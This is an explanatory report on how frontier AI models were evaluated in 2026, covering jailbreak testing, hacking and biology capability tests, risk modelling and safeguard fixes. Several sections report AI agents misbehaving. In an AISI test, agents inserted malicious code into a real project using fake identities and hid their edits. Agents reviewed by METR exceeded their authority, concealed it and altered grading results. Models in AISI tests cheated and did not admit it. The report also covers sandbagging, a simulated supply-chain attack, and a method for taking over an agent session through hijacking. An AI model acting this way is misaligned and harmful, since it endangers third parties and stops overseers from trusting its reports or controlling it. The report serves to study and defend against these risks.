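In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. By July its staff were also attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally. A successful attack is strong evidence of a weakness, but a week of failed attempts may only mean that the testers lacked a good idea. Evaluators also need capability tests to judge how much a weakness matters, because a jailbreak does little damage if the model has no dangerous capabilities.

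### A test that reached real people

Capability tests measure what a model can do when told to, but in July 2026 AISI accidentally learned what some models would do without being told.

The institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It made 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. As was then standard, it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block hacking, and given the agents internet access so they could download tools. On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

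AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs reviewed. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, meaning software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The institute found no resulting harm.

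By these figures, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, but this isn't a reliable rate for the model. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The runs therefore influenced each other, and most of the actions were part of one continuous effort.

Mistakes in the test contributed to the agents' behaviour. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. OpenAI explains that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not cover how the agents could use the internet. These mistakes only partly explain the behaviour, because some agents behaved the same way even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not establish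 whether or when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people.

The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access when testing earlier, weaker models, and admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough. Its staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation. The institute is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run, and extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution. The drawback of tighter controls is that an agent without internet access has fewer tools than a real attacker. OpenAI and Anthropic also had tests that year in which agents broke into real organisations.

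### Recreating the behaviour in a simulation

In September, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would attempt a similar attack. This time the internet, the software projects and the people reviewing the code were simulated, and the agent had no connection to the outside world. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the agent received a summary of earlier failed attempts at its assigned task, then proposed an attack on targets outside the task.

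GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra built trust with harmless contributions, then used fake identities to argue for its code until the simulated reviewer approved it.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) also reports that GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on other targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. The model often asked for permission before attacking. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably not written by a person. The two older models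 never asked, so a developer that saw only the requests for permission might have concluded that GPT-6 Astra was the most cautious of the three.

The supervisor's vague reply makes the result harder to interpret, because some of these runs partly measured how the model interprets an unclear answer. But supervisors in real companies also give unclear answers, and vagueness does not explain the attacks that followed the stricter instructions.

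AISI considers simulation awareness, a form of evaluation awareness, the main limitation. Hiding the signs of a simulation is difficult. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

The September test could target this behaviour because AISI had already seen something like it in July. AISI thinks tests based on past incidents can be greatly expanded. They are less useful for finding failures that no earlier model has shown, and AISI calls that search an urgent and unsolved technical problem.

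### Looking for hidden objectives

An agent test shows what a model does in a particular situation. In an audit for hidden objectives, investigators look for an aim behind the model's behaviour, because that aim could cause trouble in situations nobody has tested.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers examined whether such an audit can work by giving a model a bad objective and challenging other researchers to find it. The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them.

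The team trained a model on invented documents that described 52 such mistakes, including a supposed preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of them. The model also began to exploit mistakes it had only read about, so it seemed to have acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than a collection of separate habits. Further training taught it not to reveal this aim when questioned.

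Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. They attacked the model with unusual prompts, searched the training data for explanations of its odd behaviour, and inspected its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into features like those Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-4o. The investigators used the features that were active during odd answers as clues about what to look for in the training data. The fourth team could only question the model through an interface and did not discover the objective.

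This is good evidence that deeper access helps, although the experiment was small, with four teams and one model. The objective was probably also easier to find than one a model develops by accident, because the training documents described the mistakes in plain English. With an accidental objective, there might be no such documents. Government evaluators often have less access than the successful teams did. For example, the access OpenAI listed when it described its 2025 work with the British institute did not include weights or training data.

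Sandbagging has proved harder to detect. In December 2025 AISI published the results of another auditing game, which compared ten detection methods. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Methods that relied on the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Inspecting the models' internals was more promising but still unreliable.

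Further training with a single correct example restored the underperforming models' full ability. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof, because the extra training reveals the ability either way.

### Searching inside four companies

Whether a hidden aim or a dangerous skill leads to harm also depends on what a company lets its models do. METR, the independent evaluator that later placed staff inside Anthropic, examined this in a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the situation between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

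METR tested the companies' most capable internal models, with access to the models' written reasoning, and reviewed confidential information about how the companies used and monitored them. It organised the evidence under means (what harm agents could do inside a company), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's arrangements would let them). Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary, adds that METR surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI at work.

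METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which its *Progress Report* (2026) defines as a set of agents that run autonomously without people knowing. METR did not find that agents had started one. The Russian magazine Expert reports that the agents could not yet have hidden one from a proper investigation by security staff.

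Expert reports that METR examined 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user did not want. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its authority and concealed this. One agent wrote a program that changed the agent's result in the grading system's memory and then deleted itself. Agents often had about the same permissions as employees, and none of the four companies had strict rules requiring people to supervise them. An evaluator with only a copy of the model could have discovered the agent's tricks, but not that the companies lacked such rules.

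The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report. Each also received a private report on its own models. METR stated that the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. The arrangement may have suited companies that were unwilling to accept embedded evaluations. Google and Meta took part, but the embedded evaluations announced later in the year were at Anthropic and OpenAI.

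### South Korean practice

South Korea's AI Safety Institute tests both models and finished services. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (정, 2026) reports that the institute examines recent Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, other areas of national security and autonomous action. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that the institute had evaluated the models in the government's programme to develop Korean foundation models, and had taken part in assessments for the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly before they put AI systems into use.

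The institute is changing its methods as models turn into agents. Kim said that a fixed list of questions does not show what an agent will do, so evaluators have to watch it use tools and finish a task in a virtual environment. These tests take longer and need more computing power. Kim has asked the government for a test facility that Korean companies would share. It would be cut off from outside networks, so accidents like AISI's would be less likely to affect anyone outside.

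Kim would rather have private companies specialise in different fields of testing than have his institute do it all, since a specialist in dangerous chemicals may know little about teenagers' dependence on chatbots. Selectstar, a Korean testing company, already designs evaluations around the AI service a customer uses and attacks that service to find its weaknesses. This can catch risks that a test of the underlying model would miss.

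In February 2026 the institute also brought in experts from two American research organisations, RAND and MITRE. According to ZDNet Korea, they offered to review individual companies' system designs, data flows and existing controls. One danger they discussed was prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system will read, such as an email.

The institute has also recruited eighty volunteers from the public, who began reporting AI errors and dangers in November. It checks their reports, uses them in its evaluations and shares them with the companies concerned. Volunteers are unlikely to find a weapons risk, but they use AI in more varied ways than a small professional staff would think of.

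Kim's main difficulty is getting access to models. He said companies do not let the institute test their models just because it wants to, and he hopes to gain access through diplomacy and new rules. The reports required by the AI Basic Act do not give the institute a model to test.

### Joint tests across languages and cultures

Kim also warned that the same model can produce different safety results in English and Korean, so a good score abroad is weak evidence of how safe the model is for Korean users. Joint tests by several institutes support his warning.

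*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a Singapore-led exercise by the institutes' international network. The participants tested two models with public weights in ten languages, including Korean, Japanese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm.

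The graders were a second source of error. Both people and language models judged the answers, and the reliability of the models also varied. An institute may therefore record a dangerous answer as safe if its automated judge handles the language badly. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, because a literal translation of a question about fraud may describe a scam that people in the country wouldn't recognise.

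Two small open tests of this kind show that an evaluator who works only in English can miss risks, even when the English tests are excellent. The results don't establish how the newest closed models behave in each language.

A later joint exercise applied the approach to agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. South Korea has also worked with a Singaporean institute on agent safety, and in October 2026 about 30 researchers and engineers from the Japanese and Korean institutes met for their first joint technical workshop. 日本時事新聞 reports that they discussed how to account for language and culture in evaluations. The Korean side presented its work on red-teaming models that handle images and sound as well as text. Japan is developing its own tests in eight areas, including bias, false information, leaks and agents. The two institutes have not announced a joint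 test.

Institutes can also jointly test a model without its developer's help if the weights are public. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models.

### Models that cheat

Some models pass a test by breaking its rules. AISI defines cheating as taking an unintended shortcut to a goal by acting outside the task's scope or against its rules. A model that cheats does not necessarily intend to deceive anyone. Models have searched the internet for solutions, probed the test software for the answer and attacked machines that were not part of the task.

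AISI used a language model to look for cheating in records of its hacking tests. All the tested models sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). More capable models did not consistently try to cheat more often, so differences in training seem to matter more than ability. The true rates may be higher because the language model checking the records can miss cases.

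AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models, when asked afterwards, did not reliably admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They also often left it out of their written reasoning. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. According to Expert, at least 16% of the apparent successes on the longest tasks in METR's tests were cheating. AISI believes that no successful cheating has inflated its published results, but it bases this on manual review, which evaluators may not have time for before a release.

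Cheating can also reveal a hidden risk. In one evaluation, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's test systems, and only the security on those systems stopped it. The run was worthless as a measure of hacking skill, but it showed how far the model would go when it had no legitimate way to succeed.

### Tasks that become too easy

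A test also stops being useful when models solve all of it. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by the time a human expert would need, and tracks progress by estimating the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the figure for the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

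Then Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest tasks, which would take an expert eight to twelve hours, on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI could still tell that the model was very capable, but it could no longer measure how capable. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that it could not calculate a figure. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but it understates what a determined attacker could achieve.

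AISI therefore built a much harder range, called Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive research. It has better defences than the earlier ranges and no planted route for an attack. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the work took five months and that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

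AISI announced on 1 December that two AI models had solved the hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | Complete successes | Reported (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | April |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | May |
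| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | May |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | December |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December |

Another GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

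The result is less alarming than the perfect scores suggest. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and one Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to gain themselves, although they still had no passwords. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time under the same test conditions in which the newer models succeeded, so these advantages alone do not explain the newer models' success.

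AISI plans to fix the mistake and test models both from outside the network and from inside it. This will help it distinguish the ability to break in from the ability to take over. If the next models succeed from both positions, AISI will again know only the minimum they can do.

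## How test results become an estimate of risk

A test score measures what a model did under conditions the evaluators chose. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts, but nobody can tell from this how many criminals would try the same attack on a real company, how often the model's safeguards would stop them, or how much damage they would do.

In biology, people using a language model can score much lower on a test than a model does alone. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, while the latest language models scored 55% to 61%. Biology novices who used language models scored 28%. The novices may have had weaker models, but they probably also struggled to ask the right questions and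 recognise wrong answers.

### From attempts to harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, divide the risk of a cyberattack into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage each success causes. They assume that attackers can use the model without restrictions. For a released product, an estimate also has to include the chance that the safeguards fail. The harm a model adds in a year is then:

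attempts × chance that safeguards fail × added chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 200 times a year, and without AI 1% of attempts, or two a year, succeed. The criminals try to use a new model in every attempt, but they get past its safeguards only 10% of the time. When they do, their chance of success rises from 1% to 1.4%. The model therefore adds 200 × 0.10 × 0.004 = 0.08 successes a year, or one every twelve and a half years. If a successful attack causes €50 million of damage on average, the model adds €4 million a year in expected damage.

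An attack usually has several steps, and all of them have to work. Murray and colleagues multiply the chances of the steps, each estimated on the assumption that the previous step succeeded. If the attack in the example has five steps with a 40% chance each, the whole attack succeeds 0.4^5 of the time, or about 1%. If a model raises the chance of one step to 55%, the total rises to 1.4%. Even if the model made that step certain, the total would only reach 2.6%, because the attacker could still fail at the other four. A model can therefore get a perfect score on a test of one step and increase the risk only slightly.

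The example leaves out people who would not have tried without the model. Suppose 20 of them get past the safeguards each year and make one attempt each. Their whole 0.014 chance of success is due to the model, so they add 20 × 0.014 = 0.28 successes a year, three and a half times as many as the model added by helping the existing criminals.

All these factors are uncertain, and the answer changes a lot when they do.

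| Change to the example | Successes added per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.08 |
| 100 or 400 attempts, not 200 | 0.04 or 0.16 |
| Safeguards fail 2% or 50% of the time, not 10% | 0.016 or 0.4 |
| Success with the model is 0.74% or 2.62%, not 1.4% | −0.05 or 0.32 |
| 400 attempts, 50% safeguard failure and 2.62% success | 3.24 |

The negative number means the model hinders criminals, for example by giving them wrong advice. The estimate in the last row is about 40 times the original, although none of the three changes is extreme.

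The factors are unlikely to all be at their worst at once, so analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range that experts consider plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This produces a spread of possible risks instead of a single figure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the whole procedure, in which analysts first estimate the risk without AI and then ask experts how each factor would change if a model could solve certain test tasks.

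Using only the most likely value of each factor can make the risk look too small. If the safeguards are equally likely to fail 2% or 50% of the time, the average is 26%, and the model adds 0.21 successes a year instead of 0.08. Similarly, if one success in a hundred causes €10 billion of damage and the rest cause €50 million, the model in the original example adds about €12 million a year, three times as much as before.

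### What ten attempts can show

The success rates used in such a calculation often come from very few runs. AISI reported that the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer checkpoint did so in 6 of 10, so the success rate appears to have doubled.

A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. If p is the observed success rate and n the number of attempts, its limits are:

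(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 76% to 100% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |

The intervals for the two checkpoints overlap widely. This does not rule out an improvement, but a direct comparison gives little reason to be confident of one. If the checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed, and this is better evidence of improvement.

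More attempts would narrow the interval, but the interval accounts only for random variation between attempts. If the simulated network has no defenders watching it, or the evaluators gave the model poor tools, a thousand attempts would precisely measure the model's success rate under conditions that differ from those of a real attack.

### A trial in a biology laboratory

Tests on models alone can't measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains by using a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured it with a randomised controlled trial. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

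From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the inventory included materials they did not need. Three core tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

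Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference is too small to be meaningful. The group with models did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, and finished about six days sooner. It also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

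Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that the models reduced the chance of success. They put the probability of a benefit at 85.5%, so the trial does not prove that the models gave no help.

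The trial could also easily have missed a substantial effect on its main outcome. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to finish, but far fewer did. At those lower rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It was better at ruling out very large effects, and an uplift of more than 2.6 times on a typical task looks unlikely for those models and users.

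Novices have done much better with AI on work that needs only a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of eight sets of biosecurity tasks in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. One explanation for why AI has helped less in the laboratory is that the work there depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by doing and find hard to put into words.

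Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models' mistakes were also part of the reason. SecureBio and RAND, the organisations behind their study, reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the language model group as having asked for the right materials. Many of them had asked for several pieces of DNA, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

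Those 29 may have been more able than the others, so 41% is probably too optimistic for novices in general. Still, choosing the pieces is a task for a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

### What the trial can say about later models

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, which made the tasks easier than a real project. But they had only four hours of training with language models, and two fifths of those with access to the models never uploaded an image, so practised users might get more help from the same models. Because the trial measured how novices performed in mid-2025, it can't set an upper limit for models released more than a year later.

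A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), argues that such trials have become more necessary because simpler tests no longer provide reassurance. When models did worse than experts on biology questions, a company could use the scores to help rule out a serious danger. Now that models do better than experts, a high score could mean either a large risk or a small one. But a trial takes many weeks, and companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out during this trial.

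The co-author therefore proposes a trial about every six months, to check whether the quick tests between trials are still reasonably accurate. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, and adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there. The plan makes sense only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after bad results, so it does not work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

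Even a reliable figure for laboratory uplift would be only one factor in the risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasts to estimate the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. They defined such an outbreak as an accidental or deliberate release that kills at least 100,000 people or causes $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. After learning that the trial had found less uplift than most of them expected, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median to 0.2%.

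The forecasters also considered a future trial in which AI raised the share of novices who completed the core tasks from 5% to 25%. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk then rose to 0.7%, roughly double, for a fivefold increase in the completion rate. That is plausible, since an outbreak could also begin with an expert or an accident, and a novice with laboratory skills would still need the motive and the materials. But these estimates are opinions about a rare event, and there is no long record of similar outbreaks to check them against.

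### Capability thresholds

Before a release, most leading developers rely on the capability thresholds in their own safety policies rather than calculating expected harm. OpenAI's policy, for example, has a High and a Critical level for hacking. Critical roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and on 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model.

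Anthropic sorts the help a model could give with chemical and biological weapons into two levels, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, even though it said the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if its safeguards were off.

A threshold is practical because a company can apply it without knowing how many terrorists there are. But Murray and colleagues argue that a company that never measures risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. In the invented example, halving the safeguard failure rate would halve the added harm, but the model's position relative to a threshold would stay the same because its ability wouldn't change.

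The response to a test result also depends on the burden of proof. Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards when a model can take over a network in at least half its attempts. A result of 3 in 10 is below the threshold, but the uncertainty interval reaches 60%. A company that requires proof of the ability before acting would not add the safeguards, while one that acts unless it can rule the ability out would add them. Several developers took the second approach for biological weapons risks in 2025. It is better for latent risks because a weak test then leads to more caution instead of less.

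Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies stop development or withhold a model when it crosses a threshold, while others bring in the next set of safeguards. The European Code of Practice requires a safety margin to allow for poor elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people get around. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave out this margin.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows how a company can make a vague threshold testable. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The study, led by Amazon researchers, looked for "material uplift", an improvement over public tools that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. The researchers decided in advance who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack a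 plan has to cover, and how specialists would score it. All the scenarios involved at least 100 casualties.

One group of non-experts wrote attack plans with the model, and a second used an ordinary search engine. A third wrote plans without the model, then revised them with it. This design separates how much the model helps people write a plan from how much it helps them improve one. The specialists did not know which group had written each plan.

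By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions in all four fields, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A company that looked only at the quality of the instructions would have reported a danger in all four fields, although in some of them non-experts could apparently plan about as well with a search engine. However, the study measured only plans on paper, and the biology trial with novices showed that having a plan can be far from achieving the result.

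### Safety cases

A threshold marks the level of risk at which a company should worry. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Engineers use safety cases in several other industries. Ziosi and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use them for some risks, and that people in government, industry and research have recommended using them when deciding whether to release a system.

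A safety case for the invented example might include the claim that the model adds fewer than 0.1 successful attacks a year. That claim would rest on three others: that criminals make about 200 attempts a year, that safeguards fail 10% of the time, and that the model raises the chance of success by 0.4 percentage points. Each would need its own evidence. The state may know more about the number of attempts, and the developer more about the safeguards.

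This helps a reviewer find the weak point. If the safeguards fail 13% of the time, the model adds 0.104 successes and the case no longer holds, so the reviewer would want to know whether the 10% failure rate came from a month of skilled attacks or an afternoon of careless ones.

Critics doubt that safety cases suit AI, because engineers designed them for mature technologies that change slowly. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. This objection is serious for latent risks, because a case about five known steps of an attack does not cover a different route that only the model would find. A safety case is still better than an unexplained decision, provided the people who approve it also read the evidence against it.

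### The dispute over numbers

Supporters of numerical estimates point to nuclear power and aviation, which moved from verbal descriptions of risk to calculations. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "high" may not notice that one expects twice as many attackers while the other expects more effective attacks. If they put numbers on each, they can see the difference and look for evidence on both points.

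The researchers modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, using test scores from 2025, and found that AI increased the expected damage in seven. For one kind, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, they compared estimates from nine human experts with estimates from language models playing the part of experts. The two sets of estimates were largely similar for the chances of success, but differed much more for quantities such as the number of attackers. Their figures for the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

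Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. In two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk, which they attribute partly to how the language models handled uncertainty. One human expert apparently ignored the baseline without AI and gave a figure three times lower. Readers can easily spot such errors in a published model, but not if they see only the final number.

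Sceptics think some of these numbers are not worth having. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* argues that evidence about the past is limited, models change quickly, and behaviour in tests does not always predict behaviour in use. Ziosi and colleagues add that some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to quantify, and that others, such as loss of control, have no historical data. A precise-looking score can hide this uncertainty and lead to more spending on the harms that are easiest to measure.

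The outbreak forecasts support the sceptics on this point. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. A headline figure of "0.3%" would suggest much more agreement than there was. But calling the risk "low" would also have hidden the disagreement, and without numbers readers could not have seen how large the disagreement was.

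Numbers are most useful for comparisons. The invented example shows that an error in the safeguard failure rate could matter more than an error in the number of attempts, so evaluators should spend more time on the safeguards. It can't establish how many attacks will happen. For absolute estimates, reporting a range with its assumptions is more honest than reporting a single number. The European code allows companies to express risk in numbers, words or both, which is reasonable for now but makes their reports difficult to compare.

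### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Whether 0.08 additional attacks a year is acceptable depends on what people gain from the model and who suffers the attacks, and no calculation can determine it. Ziosi and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aviation accidents. Frontier AI developers usually set their own limits, although most of the people who would suffer from an attack are neither their customers nor their shareholders.

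The American and British evaluators can argue that a risk is too high, but they cannot impose a limit. Under the European code, the company chooses its criteria and must justify them to the AI Office, and the Commission can intervene later. A Chinese state committee set a 90% pass mark for sampled answers, but this limit does not measure harm.

Judging each risk separately can also leave the total risk too high. If a model carries ten independent risks, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' policies often do not explain how to combine risks, or whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable.

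The same problem arises between companies. Suppose five developers release equally capable models, and the safeguards of each fail 10% of the time. A criminal who can try all five needs only one to fail, and if the failures are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Together, the five models would then add 0.33 successful attacks a year, about four times what each developer would calculate for its own model. The true figure would probably be lower, since a trick that works on one model often works on another, so the failures aren't fully independent. A government evaluator that tests the safeguards of all five could work out that figure, but a developer that knows only its own failure rate can't.

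## How countermeasures are chosen and checked

When an evaluator finds a weakness, or a risk estimate is higher than people will accept, the developer usually has to fix the product. The evaluator then attacks it again to check whether the fix worked.

### From a private report to a fix

Evaluators report a weakness privately first, since a public report would help criminals use it before the developer could fix it. CAISI did this in July 2025, when it found a way to take over a ChatGPT Agent session. OpenAI says the attack relied on two software flaws that CAISI's team at first considered useless because of other protections. The team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

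CAISI recognised how serious the two software flaws were because its team knew both conventional hacking and the weaknesses of AI agents. A reviewer who saw only the software flaws might have ranked them as minor.

Once engineers can reproduce a problem, they look for its cause. A forbidden answer may reach a user because the model failed to refuse, a filter did not recognise the request, or the request took a route that no filter covered. Each cause needs a different repair. The British institute's reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards led to software changes, retrained classifiers and corrections to how the company enforced its rules. One group of faults let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering a check, so retraining would not have fixed them.

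The evaluators then attack the repaired version, and somebody decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Towards the end of the work with OpenAI, the British testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past all the safeguards, and they set off many alarms while developing an attack. OpenAI argues that a criminal who did the same would probably lose the account before finishing. That is reasonable, though a criminal with many accounts might last longer. OpenAI itself decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and it released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 while the joint testing continued.

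### The fixes disclosed in September 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic both described their work with the two institutes on 12 September 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) concerns its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop jailbreaks. The institutes received several versions of the classifiers, along with models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. They could also see the score the classifiers gave each attempt, so they knew when an attack was getting closer to success.

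| Product | Weakness | Change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Two software flaws that allowed a takeover when combined with hijacking | OpenAI fixed the flaws | One business day |
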